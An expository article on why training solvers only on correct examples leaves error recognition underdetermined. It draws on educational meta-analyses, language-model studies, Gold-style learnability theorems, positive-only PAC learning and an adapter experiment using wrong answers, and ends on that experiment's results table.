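# Learning from negative examples: what training only on correct behaviour leaves out

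## Positive and negative examples, and how solvers are trained on them

Many machine learning systems learn almost entirely from examples of the task done correctly. Suppose a pupil has learned to solve linear equations the same way, from a booklet of correct worked solutions, and her teacher asks her to mark someone else's solution. The equation is 3(x − 2) = 12, the second line reads 3x − 2 = 12, and the final answer is x = 14/3. She solves the equation herself, gets x = 6, and concludes that something is wrong. Finding the incorrect line is harder. The line 3x − 2 = 12 isn't in her booklet, but neither are most correct lines, so she can't infer much from its absence. If the exercise were a proof, she would have no final number to compare and might not notice the error at all.

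A *solver* here is any trained system that produces an answer, a proof, a plan or a sequence of actions for a task, such as a language model doing mathematics or a robot arm stacking boxes. A *positive example* is an example of correct or wanted behaviour. A *negative example* is an example of wrong or unwanted behaviour that the training procedure treats as wrong; it is not enough for a mistake to appear in the data. *Positive-only training* uses only positive examples.

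The central claim is that training a solver only on correct examples shows it what to do but can leave open what counts as wrong. Sometimes this does no harm, because the correct examples and what the solver has already learned are enough to rule out wrong answers. In other cases, plausible wrong answers stay nearly as probable as before, and the solver is bad at spotting them. Producing correct output and recognising wrong output are different abilities, and the example of the pupil shows that a learner can be good at one and worse at the other.

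Educational research relevant to her case gives only weak support for using wrong examples. *A framework for learning from erroneous examples and meta-analysis of empirical research* (Alemdag, Eichelmann and Narciss, 2025) pooled 42 papers that compared erroneous worked examples with correct ones or with plain problem-solving. The erroneous examples had a weak advantage, 0.136 of a standard deviation, and helped more when the materials explained the error or prompted the learner to explain it. In mathematics, *A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance* (Barbieri, Miller-Cotto, Clerjuste and colleagues, 2023) found that worked examples of all kinds raised performance by 0.48 of a standard deviation, and that studies using only correct examples showed larger gains than studies that included incorrect ones. Those studies may differ in other ways, so the direct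 comparisons in the first meta-analysis are probably the better guide. Both averages concern learning or performance as a whole, so little follows from them about marking in particular.

The gap between solving problems and judging solutions is more visible in language models. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes models that excel at competitions with numerical answers after training that rewards correct final answers. These models often accepted written proofs with obvious logical flaws. When a model wrote a proof and assessed it in the same response, it tended to declare the proof correct even where a separate *checker* (a model trained to judge whether an attempt or a step is correct) easily found faults. The training had marked final answers right or wrong, so marking answers does not by itself teach a model to judge arguments. Models judged proofs better once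 Shao and colleagues trained them to do so directly, starting from proofs that mathematicians had graded.

Models are also worse at correcting an error in their own output than the same error in a user's message. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) placed identical errors in either a user's message or the model's own unfinished response, and compared how often the model still reached the right answer. Across 14 open models without special training in extended reasoning, accuracy was on average 64.5% lower, in relative terms, when the error was in the model's own response. Appending "Wait" after the error removed most of the gap, which suggests that the models could correct the error but did not. Tsui attributes this to the training data, because the median example in five common fine-tuning datasets contains no correction words such as "Wait" or "However". Models did worse on errors that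 had not been planted. Of the mistakes they had made themselves and left uncorrected, they caught only 4.3% to 10.8% when the same mistakes came from outside, and a lack of knowledge may explain much of the remainder.

Neither result describes a permanent limit. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports that the strongest models check most kinds of formal proof well, and that the most common mistake, at every level of ability, is rejecting a correct proof.

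### Imitation, filtering and reinforcement

*Imitation* means training a solver to make demonstrated behaviour more probable. Each training item pairs a question with a demonstrated answer, and training adjusts the solver's weights to raise the log-probability of that answer. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, so the log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the question and the tokens before it. Language model researchers call this supervised fine-tuning. In robotics it is called behaviour cloning, and the demonstrations record the action an expert took in each situation. Pretraining, the long first phase in which a language model learns to predict the next token of ordinary text, is also imitation, on a very large scale and with no selection for correctness beyond any cleaning the developers did.

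*Filtering*, also called rejection sampling, uses the solver's own successful attempts as demonstrations. It samples many attempts at each problem, uses a test to select the successful ones, and trains the solver to imitate them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes STaR, an early method of this kind, as training on "successful rationales", meaning written-out reasoning that led to the right answer. The test also identifies the failed attempts, but filtering discards them, so no training step directly lowers their probability.

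*Reinforcement learning with an automatic answer check* also trains on the failures. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) describes a form in which the solver samples an attempt and a program compares the final answer with the known one. The attempt earns +1 if it is correct and −1 if it is not, and every token in it receives the same score. Training raises the probability of attempts with positive scores, much as imitation would, and lowers the probability of the others. A training signal that lowers probability is a *penalty*. Filtering, in its simplest form, is the same procedure with 0 in place of −1, so failures have no direct effect on training.

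Many systems score each attempt relative to other attempts at the same problem. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, samples a group of attempts, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. If two of eight attempts succeed, each success counts for about +1.73 and each failure for about −0.58. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the problem provides no training signal. The check that decides whether an attempt succeeded can also be wrong. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* points out that a model may solve a problem but write the answer in an unexpected format, and a crude comparison then penalises correct work.

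The attempts in this procedure are *on-policy*, meaning that they come from the current version of the solver. Human demonstrations and attempts from other models or older versions of the solver are *off-policy*.

A language model normally sees failures marked as failures only in the last phase of training. Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, divide training into pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and learning from feedback, and place the first negative examples in the feedback phase. Until then, the model learns by imitation. In the feedback phase, the marks may come from an answer check or from people who preferred one response to another.

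### Absent, unmarked and marked

Pretraining text is full of errors, so a model has already encountered them before the last phase. The important distinction is how the training procedure handles them, and three conditions need separate names.

Wrong behaviour may be *absent* from training, as it was from the pupil's booklet. The solver can then rely only on the correct examples and its existing general tendencies.

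A negative example may be in the training data but *unmarked*. Training then makes it more probable, like everything else in the data. Examples include errors in pretraining text and *spurious steps*, which are wrong or irrelevant steps in a solution whose final answer is correct. A filter that checks only the answer doesn't remove them. Researchers sometimes train on unmarked negative examples deliberately. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026), for example, describes models fine-tuned on wrong solutions the way models are normally fine-tuned on correct ones.

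A bad attempt may also be present and *marked* as wrong, meaning that the training procedure acts on the mark by penalising the attempt, contrasting it with a good one, or training a checker to label it wrong. A warning written into the text is weaker. *Learning from Negative Examples* (2025) finds that models trained on material framed as a warning learn to produce what the warning is about, and concludes that such passages should count as positive examples for the purposes of learning. Next-token training teaches a model to predict both the sentence "never write the following" and whatever follows it.

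### Logits and the update rule

How a penalty differs from imitation is easiest to see at a single choice. At each step a solver gives every option v a score z_v, its *logit*. The *softmax* function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total:

p_v = exp(z_v) / Σ_u exp(z_u)

Only differences between logits count, since adding the same number to all of them changes nothing. Now suppose training takes a step to raise the log-probability of one option, y. From the softmax, log p_y = z_y − log Σ_u exp(z_u). The slope of this expression with respect to z_y is 1 − p_y, and with respect to any other logit z_v it is −p_v. With step size η, the update is therefore:

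- z_y rises by η(1 − p_y);
- every other z_v falls by η p_v.

A penalty on y reverses both signs, so z_y falls by η(1 − p_y) and every other z_v rises by η p_v. McGill University's lecture slides *Gradient-Bandit Algorithms* (2023) derive the same rule for a learner choosing among actions, where the sign depends on whether the reward was above or below the running average. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) applies the rule to language models and writes a penalty as an ordinary step with a negative learning rate. Zhu and colleagues differentiate the probability instead of its logarithm, so their formulas have an extra factor of p_y, but the directions are the same.

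Suppose a solver has four options for completing "7 × 8 =", and the correct answer is 56. This example uses a training step size of 1, far larger than real training would use.

| Option | Before | After raising 56 | After penalising 54 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 | 50% | 67.4% | 68.7% |
| 54 | 30% | 18.2% | 12.4% |
| 48 | 15% | 10.6% | 14.5% |
| 15 | 5% | 3.9% | 4.4% |

Both steps raise the probability of the correct answer by about the same amount. The penalty contains no information that 56 is correct. It raises 56 because 56 was already the most likely of the remaining answers. If the solver had started with 48 as the most likely of them, 48 would have gained the most.

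The factor 1 − p_y also makes imitation steps shrink as they succeed and penalty steps grow. Once an answer has a probability of 99%, imitating it raises its logit by only a hundredth of the step size. When an option has already fallen to 1%, each further penalty still lowers its logit by 0.99 of the step size.

One objection to using negative examples is that they may seem to add nothing that enough positive ones could not supply. Probabilities sum to one, so raising the probability of the correct answer must lower the total probability of the wrong ones. The objection holds in the table. Raising 56 lowered 54, the most probable wrong answer, the most, because each wrong answer's logit falls in proportion to its current probability.

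A real solver differs from the table in two respects. Its logits all depend on shared weights, so a change that raises the logit of one answer can also raise those of similar answers. The alternatives are also far more numerous, since they include every text the model could write, and the probability that the correct answer gains may come largely from irrelevant text that nobody was likely to mistake for an answer. Raising the probability of the correct answer must therefore lower the total probability of the alternatives, but it need not lower the probability of each one.

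The most important negative examples are *near misses*, wrong examples that closely resemble correct ones. The idea goes back to Patrick Winston's 1970 MIT thesis, *Learning structural descriptions from examples*, which describes a program that learned concepts such as "arch" from simple descriptions of blocks. As Cardiff University's *A Blocks World Learning Example* outlines the method, further correct examples widen the program's definition and near misses restrict it. For example, an almost-arch whose uprights do not support the top block teaches the program that the support is essential. Hamdan and Yuret, who credit Winston, looked for the same distinction in language models and found that training them to imitate correct answers barely lowered the likelihood of plausible wrong ones.

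## What correct examples alone can and cannot determine

The models in Hamdan and Yuret's experiments were trained on a limited number of correct answers, and more correct answers might have made the plausible wrong ones less likely. Learning theorists have studied the extreme case, in which a learner with unlimited memory and computing time receives correct examples forever. Under weak conditions, such a learner can reach a point after which everything new it produces is correct, but it usually cannot recognise incorrect output without further information.

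### Gold's model of learning in the limit

E. Mark Gold introduced the basic model in 1967. In this model, a *language* is any set of strings, such as the grammatical sentences of English or the valid proofs in some logic. The learner is given a class of candidate languages, one of which is the target. It receives one string at a time and, after each one, guesses which candidate is the target.

Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles (2007), in *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data*, describe Gold's two ways of presenting a target language. A *text* contains every string in the language and no others, in any order and with any repetitions. An *informant* lists every possible string and labels each one as inside or outside the language. A text therefore corresponds to positive-only training, while an informant also includes negative examples.

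The learner *identifies* the target *in the limit* if, after a finite number of steps, it names the right language and never changes its answer again. It does not have to detect when this has happened. A class is identifiable if a single learner succeeds on every language in the class, whatever the order of the strings. The difficulty comes from telling candidate languages apart. A class with only one language is trivially identifiable, because a learner can name that language from the start.

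Some very simple classes are not identifiable from texts. Let numbers stand in for strings, and let the class contain every finite set of natural numbers together with the infinite set N of all natural numbers. Suppose a learner can identify every finite set. The following sequence then defeats it on N:

1. Present the number 1 again and again. This is a text for {1}, so the learner must at some point name {1}.
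2. At that moment, switch to presenting 2 again and again. The whole sequence so far is now the beginning of a text for {1, 2}, so the learner must at some point name {1, 2}.
3. Switch to 3 and wait for {1, 2, 3}, then switch to 4, and continue in this way forever.

The complete sequence contains every natural number, so it is a text for N. But the learner changes its answer after each of the infinitely many switches and never settles on N. Any learner that identifies all the finite sets must therefore fail on N. A learner that always names N is wrong about every finite set.

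The argument holds however much memory or ingenuity the learner has. *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science* (Johnson, 2004) states it in a general form that applies to any class containing an endlessly growing chain of languages, each inside the next, together with the union of the chain. Many familiar classes contain such a chain. According to the abstract of Gold's paper, as reproduced in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography, no learner can identify from texts even the regular languages, which are the patterns that a machine with a fixed, finite memory can recognise.

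With an informant, the learner can use a simple method. It lists the candidates, with N first and the finite sets after it, and always names the first one that agrees with all the labels so far. Every candidate before the target differs from it on at least one number, which the informant eventually labels. Only finitely many candidates come before the target, so the labels eliminate all of them after some finite time. If the target is {1, 2, 3}, for example, the label for 4 eliminates N.

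The same method fails on a text because no example ever eliminates N. A candidate that contains the whole target and more is consistent with every correct example. With labels, the method works for any *countable* class, meaning one whose members can be listed, provided the learner can test whether a given string belongs to a given candidate.

In 1980 Dana Angluin found exactly which classes avoid the problem. Each language in the class needs a finite *tell-tale*, a set of its own strings such that no other candidate both contains those strings and fits strictly inside the language. In symbols, for a collection L₁, L₂, L₃, …, the condition is:

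for every i there is a finite set Tᵢ ⊆ Lᵢ such that no j satisfies Tᵢ ⊆ Lⱼ ⊊ Lᵢ.

For a computable learner, there must also be a procedure that lists the members of Tᵢ when given i. Once the learner has seen all of Tᵢ, it can safely guess Lᵢ. If Lᵢ is wrong, the target cannot be a proper subset of Lᵢ, so some later example must fall outside Lᵢ and show that the guess was wrong.

The finite sets alone satisfy Angluin's condition, because each can serve as its own tell-tale. Adding N violates the condition, because any finite subset T of N is itself a candidate that contains T and lies strictly inside N. An infinite class can still be learnable. Johnson points out that if no two candidates share a string, a single example is enough to identify the right one. Whether a class can be learned from correct examples depends on how its candidates overlap, not on how complex any one of them is.

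### Producing correct output and detecting errors

Most solvers only have to produce correct output that was not in their training data, without naming the rule that separates correct from incorrect output. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, made this the goal in Gold's model. Their only other change was to require every candidate language to be infinite, since otherwise the learner could run out of new strings. The learner sees a text, outputs one string at each step, and succeeds if from some point on every output is a string in the target language that has not yet appeared in the text. They proved that a single algorithm achieves this for every countable collection of candidate languages.

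In one of their examples, generation is easy but identification is impossible. The candidates are arithmetic progressions of whole numbers. Some start at a particular number and go upwards, and others extend in both directions. A learner that has seen every number from −50 to 80 cannot tell whether the progression starts at −50 or continues downwards, and an opponent can exploit this doubt forever, as in the proof above. But a learner that has seen only 7 and 12 can safely output 17, 22, 27 and so on, because every progression in the collection that contains 7 and 12 also contains those numbers.

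In other collections no new string is safe in this sense, so the general proof needs a further idea. Call a language *critical* at a given moment if it contains all the examples so far and lies inside every earlier language in the list that also contains them. The argument then has three steps:

- Every language listed before the target K either contains all of K or lacks some string of K. The text eventually eliminates each one that lacks a string. From then on, K lies inside all the surviving languages before it, so K is critical and stays critical.
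- Of any two critical languages, the one later in the list lies inside the earlier one. This follows directly from the definition.
- At step t, the learner examines the first t languages, takes the last critical one among them, and outputs its first string that has not yet appeared. Once t is large enough, that language is either K or something inside K, so the output is correct.

The learner succeeds by being cautious. It generates correctly without ever learning whether it is drawing on the whole target or only a small part of it.

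Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, studied when a language model's errors can be detected automatically. Their detector receives a text for the target K, the set of all correct statements, and can check whether any particular string is in G, the set of everything a language model might output. It succeeds if it eventually settles on the right answer to whether G contains anything outside K. Karbasi and colleagues proved that such a detector exists for a countable collection exactly when the collection is identifiable. Detecting errors is therefore as hard as Gold's original problem, and correct examples alone are not enough for most collections.

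The proof shows how to build a detector from a learner that can identify K, and how to build such a learner from a detector. The detector takes the learner's current guess at K and searches a growing list of strings for one that is in G but outside the guess. In the other direction, a learner with a detector can test each candidate language as though it were a model's output. It uses the text to eliminate candidates that lack some string of K, and the detector to eliminate candidates that contain a string outside K. Only K passes both tests, so the learner names the first candidate in the list that passes.

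With labelled negative examples, detection becomes possible for every countable collection. Given an informant, the detector looks for a string in G that is labelled "incorrect". If G contains an error, the informant eventually presents it, and if G contains none, the detector never raises a false alarm.

The theorem explains how a solver could be good at producing correct work but poor at spotting errors, as Shao and colleagues found with written proofs. It cannot fully explain their result, because their models had received marks on their final answers. The positive result also depends on an exhaustive answer key, because the detector with labels does not generalise from some errors to others and has to encounter the relevant error there. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many negative examples a detector needs and whether it could cope with mistakes in the labels. They call explicit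 negative examples "fundamentally necessary" for detection, which is true only if the learner has no other source of information about what is wrong.

### Avoiding errors or covering the whole language

A generator can avoid errors by outputting very little. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) gives the extreme example of a model that only outputs "I am a language model". Kleinberg and Mullainathan's learner can have a milder form of this fault, because the language it draws on may shrink as the examples accumulate. Kleinberg and Mullainathan left open whether a learner could avoid errors and still cover the whole target.

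Kalavasis and colleagues showed that, for most collections, a learner given only correct examples cannot reach a state in which it can output every correct string it has not seen and no incorrect ones. In their version, the examples are drawn at random from an unknown distribution over the target. The impossibility holds for a large family of generators, including those that predict the next token. Roughly, a generator whose possible outputs are exactly the target amounts to a description of the target, so a learner that could always build one would have solved the identification problem. With negative examples as well, a learner can achieve both full coverage and no errors for every countable collection.

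Charikar (2024), in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit*, reached a similar conclusion using a different definition of full coverage, and determined exactly which collections allow it. Partial coverage is much easier. Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, report a result by Kleinberg and Fan Wei that every countable collection allows a learner whose outputs make up at least half of the target in the long run, counted along a fixed ordering of the strings. No learner can guarantee more than half, because it is not allowed to repeat strings from the text, and in the worst case those strings make up the other half. Correct examples therefore allow error-free output with a good deal of variety, and avoiding errors conflicts with coverage only when the learner must cover everything.

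### How many correct examples a learner needs

Results about learning in the limit don't bound how long learning takes. In 1987 Natarajan studied a version in which a fixed number of examples must be enough. Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis (2025) describe this version in *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples*. Cases come at random from some distribution, and an unknown rule from a known class divides them into correct and incorrect ones. The learner sees n random correct cases, then judges new cases of both kinds. With probability at least 1 − δ, it must misjudge at most a fraction ε of the new cases, whatever the distribution and whichever rule in the class is true.

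Rectangles are learnable in this sense. Suppose the cases are points in the plane, and the correct ones lie inside an unknown rectangle with horizontal and vertical sides. The learner chooses the smallest such rectangle that contains all its examples. This rectangle lies inside the true one, so the learner never accepts an incorrect point, and its only mistake is to reject some correct points near the edges of the true rectangle.

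To bound those mistakes, draw a strip along the inside of each of the four sides, just wide enough that a random correct point falls in it with probability ε/4. If every strip contains an example, the learner misses at most a share ε of the correct points. The probability that n examples all miss a particular strip is at most (1 − ε/4)ⁿ, so the probability that some strip is empty is at most

4(1 − ε/4)ⁿ ≤ 4e^(−εn/4).

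This is below δ once n reaches (4/ε) ln(4/δ). With ε and δ both at 5%, 351 correct examples are enough, and no negative example is needed to rule out the area outside.

Half-planes, where the correct points are those on one side of an unknown straight line, behave differently. Suppose all the correct examples fall on a single point p. Pick another point q, and choose q′ so that p is halfway between them. Every half-plane that contains p must contain q or q′, because if both were outside, the whole segment between them would be outside, including p.

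Suppose there are two situations, and in each, half of all cases are at p and are correct. The other half are incorrect, and they are at q in one situation and at q′ in the other. In both situations, every example the learner gets is at p. Any half-plane it answers with must leave out p or include at least one of q and q′. So in at least one of the situations, it misjudges half of all cases with a probability of at least one half, however many examples it gets.

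A *proper* learner must answer with a rule from the original class, and the argument shows that half-planes are not properly learnable. An *improper* learner may answer with any shape. It could choose the convex hull of its examples, which is the intersection of all the half-planes that contain them, or the shape a rubber band would make around them. That solves the problem with p, but it fails when the correct cases are spread evenly around a circle. The hull then touches the circle only at the examples, so the learner rejects practically every new correct case.

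The general rule for improper learners uses the *VC dimension* of a class, the largest number of points that its rules can divide into correct and incorrect in every possible way. With labelled examples of both kinds, a class is learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite. Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning*, recall that with positive examples alone, the class of all finite intersections of the original class's rules must also have a finite VC dimension. Rectangles meet this condition because intersections of rectangles are again rectangles. Half-planes do not, because their intersections include polygons with any number of sides, which can divide any number of points on a circle in every possible way.

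Ben-David and colleagues settled the question for proper learners in 2026, provided the learners may make random choices. The class must have a finite VC dimension and a property they call uniform exterior separability. This property means that for any tolerance η there is a fixed number M such that, for any set of examples, the class contains M rules that each fit all the examples, and no point the examples leave undetermined belongs to more than a share η of those rules. The learner can then pick one of the M rules at random, and that rule is unlikely to accept any particular incorrect point. Half-planes lack this property. Each half-plane that contains p also contains q or q′, so one of those two points belongs to at least half of the rules in any list of half-planes containing p. The result also disproved a conjecture by Natarajan that would have allowed fewer classes to be learnable.

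Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra (2026), in *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC*, constructed a class of VC dimension two for which the standard axioms of set theory can neither prove nor disprove that a deterministic proper learner (one that makes no random choices) exists when only positive examples are given. This has little bearing on real solvers, because the difficulty arises only when the set of possible cases is vastly larger than the set of whole numbers, whereas there are only countably many finite texts. For countable sets of cases, the same paper gives conditions that determine whether such a learner exists.

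Allowing the learner to ask questions has more practical relevance. In Leslie Valiant's 1984 paper, the learner received only positive examples, but it could also ask whether any case of its choosing was correct, and it was never allowed to accept an incorrect case. Most researchers cite the paper for a model with both positive and negative examples. Hanneke, Velegkas and colleagues (2026) returned to the original model in *What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?* and proved that half-planes, and their counterparts in any number of dimensions, become learnable in it. Each "no" gives the learner a negative example, and the learner can ask its questions where they are most useful, for instance at q and q′.

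Some classes can't be learned exactly even if the learner can ask whether particular cases are correct. Suppose everything is correct except possibly one unknown case out of infinitely many. The learner could ask forever without finding the exception, so it can never safely accept cases it hasn't tested. If some errors are tolerable, the learner can easily learn this class from random labelled examples, because the exception either comes up often enough to be seen or is too rare to matter much.

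### When absence is evidence

The proofs about the limit assume that an opponent may arrange the examples in any order, and the two situations with p rely on a distribution chosen to make learning hard. The main reply is that real examples are often drawn at random from the correct cases, so if a certain kind of example never appears, that is some evidence that it is incorrect.

Suppose someone picks numbers from 1 to 100 according to a hidden rule, and the first four are 10, 30, 60 and 80. Both "even numbers" and "multiples of 10" fit. If every number that satisfies the rule is equally likely at each draw, a particular multiple of 10 has a probability of 1/10 under "multiples of 10" and 1/50 under "even numbers". The ratio of the probabilities for all four draws is

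(1/10)⁴ / (1/50)⁴ = 5⁴ = 625.

The examples therefore favour the narrower rule by 625 to 1. Someone who at first thought "even numbers" was a hundred times more likely should now prefer "multiples of 10" by about 6 to 1. No one has said that 22 or 48 is wrong, but a random choice of even numbers would probably have included some like them. Researchers who study how people learn concepts call this the *size principle*: each random example favours the smaller of two sets that contain it, by the ratio of their sizes.

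The result depends on how the examples were chosen. If someone had picked the four numbers for an unrelated reason and then checked that they satisfied the rule, both rules would predict the same outcome of the check, and the ratio would be 1. The result also depends on how often each kind of number is picked. If the true rule were "even numbers" but the person picked a multiple of 10 on 999 draws out of 1,000, the four examples would favour "multiples of 10" by only about 1.004 to 1.

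Random sampling does not overturn the theorems. Kalavasis and colleagues already assume random draws, but the learner does not know the distribution, so a missing string may be wrong or merely rare. Absence becomes informative when the learner knows roughly how often correct strings of that kind should appear. If a kind should make up a share p of the correct examples, about 3/p random examples will include at least one 95% of the time, so finding none suggests that the expectation is wrong. That requires 3,000 examples for a kind expected once in a thousand, and three million for one expected once in a million.

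Imitation automatically penalises strings that never appear in the training data, because any probability a model gives them is unavailable for the strings that do appear. With unlimited random examples and a perfectly flexible model, the best fit would give every string its true frequency and every wrong string a probability of zero. This is a good argument for training only on correct examples when data are plentiful and there are few ways to go wrong. For most tasks, though, the training data also lack nearly all correct outputs, just as the pupil's booklet lacked most correct lines. To learn from the absence of her incorrect line, she would have had to group the booklet's lines by the step they took and notice that none of them multiplied a bracket the way hers did.

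Linguists and philosophers have had the same argument about children. A child who hears only grammatical English could in principle acquire a larger language that also allows sentences such as "Kicked Mary the boy". Nothing the child hears would rule out the larger language, yet children don't end up speaking such languages. According to Johnson, many researchers hold that children learn language without using negative evidence, and some have concluded from Gold's theorem that children must have innate knowledge of which languages are possible. The philosophers Jesse Prinz and Fiona Cowie reply that children get indirect negative evidence. For example, a child might predict what adults will say next and treat a failed prediction as a sign that the rule behind it was wrong.

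Johnson rejects this as an answer to Gold's theorem, because the proof covers every possible learner, including one that notes its failed predictions. But he also denies that the theorem supports the case for innate knowledge. Gold requires the learner to succeed on every possible sequence of examples, however strange, and sets no time limit. Children have to succeed only in normal surroundings, and their version of the language can differ slightly from their parents', but they have to learn it within a few years.

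In those conditions, indirect evidence could well be enough. Johnson cites an estimate that a child acquires a language after hearing about 4,280,000 sentences. If those sentences were drawn at random, a construction found in one sentence in a million would have only about a 1.4% chance of never appearing. Real speech is not a random sample, but the figure suggests that a child who kept track could learn from the absence of even a fairly rare construction.

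Unlabelled data can supply the missing frequencies. In *positive-unlabelled learning*, the learner has some known positive examples and a larger set of unlabelled ones, which may be positive or negative. Medical records often fit this description because they list confirmed cases of a disease but rarely certify that anyone is free of it. Suppose 30% of all patients share a certain profile, but none of 1,000 confirmed cases do. If even 1% of true cases had that profile, the chance of seeing none among 1,000 would be about 0.004%. Almost all patients with the profile must therefore be free of the disease, provided that the confirmed cases are a random sample of all cases. They would not be if doctors seldom tested people with that profile.

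Lee and colleagues showed that the unlabelled data can come from a different population, as long as no group of cases is much rarer in the data than in reality. For instance, if half of the unlabelled records come from the right population and the rest from anywhere, no group can be more than twice as common in reality as in the data. When under-representation is limited in this way, every class with a finite VC dimension, including half-planes, becomes learnable from positive and unlabelled examples.

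The learner must still be free to answer with shapes other than half-planes. If the reference collection contains p, q and q′, and the positive examples are all at p, the sensible answer is to accept p and reject the other two, but no half-plane can do this. Lee and colleagues note that picking any rule that fits the data can fail here, and their method is more complicated than that.

### Where real training departs from the theorems

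The impossibility results apply to whole classes of possible target languages. No learner can succeed on every language in such a class, although for any single language some learner succeeds trivially. A developer who trains a solver to write proofs has only one target and can choose an architecture and training data that suit it. The solver may therefore learn from correct proofs alone to reject wrong ones, if its built-in tendencies favour the right generalisation. Gold's theorem means that this is not guaranteed, and how often it happens has to be measured by experiment.

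The theorems also assume clean data. Karbasi and colleagues argue that this makes their negative result more convincing, since a detector that fails with perfect data would hardly do better with corrupted data. They make the same point about assuming unlimited computing time and leaving out prompts. But assuming clean data makes positive results less convincing. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's learner discards a candidate language as soon as one example falls outside it, so a single unmarked error could make it permanently discard the true language. Pretraining text contains many such errors.

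Real training data are also incomplete. A text in Gold's sense eventually contains every correct string, and an informant eventually labels every string. Real negative examples are few by comparison, and they often come from one particular solver's mistakes. This may matter less than it seems, because a solver only needs to avoid the errors it is at all likely to make. But those errors can change during training, and old negative examples may then not cover the new ones.

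Developers also accept occasional errors, whereas the original theorems require a learner to make none after some point. Relaxing that requirement helps in principle, because Panigrahi and colleagues found collections for which no learner can stop making errors but some learner can make them so rarely that their share of its output falls to zero. These collections are all uncountable, so the result does not apply to the countable ones that the other theorems cover. None of the theorems allows for partly right answers.

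Finally, the theorems assume that the boundary between correct and incorrect is hidden, but in some fields it isn't. A program can verify a formal proof line by line or run code against tests. A solver with access to such a program is close to the position of Valiant's learner, since it can submit any attempt and get back a label. Informal proofs, essays and most plans have no such exact test, so the labels have to come from people or a trained checker.

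## Why near misses stay probable

Most solvers have no program that can label every attempt, so what they learn about wrong answers depends on how training on correct ones generalises. This training generalises least well to near misses. A near miss has almost all the features of the correct answer, so learning to imitate the correct answer can make both more probable. For example, a model that learns to answer "table salt" when asked for a chemical compound may also become more likely to answer "salt water", which is a mixture.

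We can calculate the effect with a very small model. Suppose a question has 100 candidate answers. One is on-topic and true, one is on-topic but false (the near miss), and the other 98 are neither on-topic nor true. The model is *log-linear*, meaning that a candidate's logit is the sum of the weights of its features. The weights are a for being on-topic and b for being true. Both start at zero, so every candidate starts with a probability of 1%. The correct answer has the logit a + b, the near miss has a, and each of the others has 0.

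Under the softmax update rule, imitating the correct answer raises each weight by the step size times the probability currently held by candidates *without* that feature. With a step size of 3, the first step gives

a = 3(1 − 0.02) = 2.94 and b = 3(1 − 0.01) = 2.97.

Before normalisation, the correct answer now scores e^5.91 ≈ 369, the near miss e^2.94 ≈ 18.9, and the other 98 still score 1 each. The total is about 486, so the near miss has gone from 1% to 18.9/486 ≈ 3.9%. The next step, again of size 3, can either imitate the correct answer a second time or penalise the near miss.

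| | Correct answer | Near miss | Other 98 together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1% | 1% | 98% |
| After imitating the correct answer once | 75.9% | 3.9% | 20.2% |
| After imitating it a second time | 91.3% | 2.3% | 6.4% |
| After penalising the near miss instead | 94.8% | 0.5% | 4.7% |

Imitation also lowers the near miss's probability, but more slowly. If training continues on the correct answer alone, the probability is back at 1% after eight steps in total and reaches 0.5% after about 23.

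The correct answer is always e^b times as probable as the near miss, so only b separates the two on-topic answers. If p is the current probability of the correct answer, an imitation step raises b by 3(1 − p) and a penalty on the near miss raises it by 3p. At p = 76%, the increases are 0.72 and 2.28. Below 50%, the imitation step raises b more. A penalty at the very start would raise b by only 0.03 while lowering a by 2.94, which would make both answers less probable and reduce the correct one from 1% to about 0.06%. So in this model, penalising a near miss is the better step only once the correct answer is already more likely than not.

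The example also makes the penalty easier to apply than it would be in practice, because there is only one near miss and it is already known. A real question has many near misses, and penalising one helps with another only if the solver represents the two errors similarly.

### Training one model on right answers and another on wrong ones

Hamdan and Yuret's experiments measured how much a language model gains from wrong answers when it already has correct ones. Hamdan and Yuret trained two *adapters*, which are small sets of added weights that change a model's behaviour while its original weights stay fixed. One adapter learned from questions paired with correct answers and the other from questions paired with wrong answers. Both learned by ordinary imitation, so the negative adapter makes wrong answers *more* probable. The wrong answers become negative examples only when the two adapters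 are combined to score an option:

score = log P₊(answer | question) − log P₋(answer | question).

The model chooses the option with the highest score. Anything that makes an answer equally likely under both adapters, such as fluency or relevance, cancels out in the subtraction. In the 100-candidate example, this would amount to removing a and keeping b.

The main test was ARC-Challenge, a set of school-level multiple-choice science questions that includes the question about compounds. For each training question, Hamdan and Yuret picked one wrong option at random as the negative example. They also used HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the right continuation of an everyday description. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly.

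| Model and test | Before this training | Correct answers only | Correct and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, ARC | 60.0 | 66.3 | 81.2 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, ARC | 63.7 | 64.1 | 80.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, ARC | 52.2 | 54.9 | 73.2 |
| Mistral-7B, HellaSwag | 83.2 | 84.7 | 96.3 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, HellaSwag | 84.6 | 83.6 | 95.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, HellaSwag | 73.1 | 72.5 | 90.7 |

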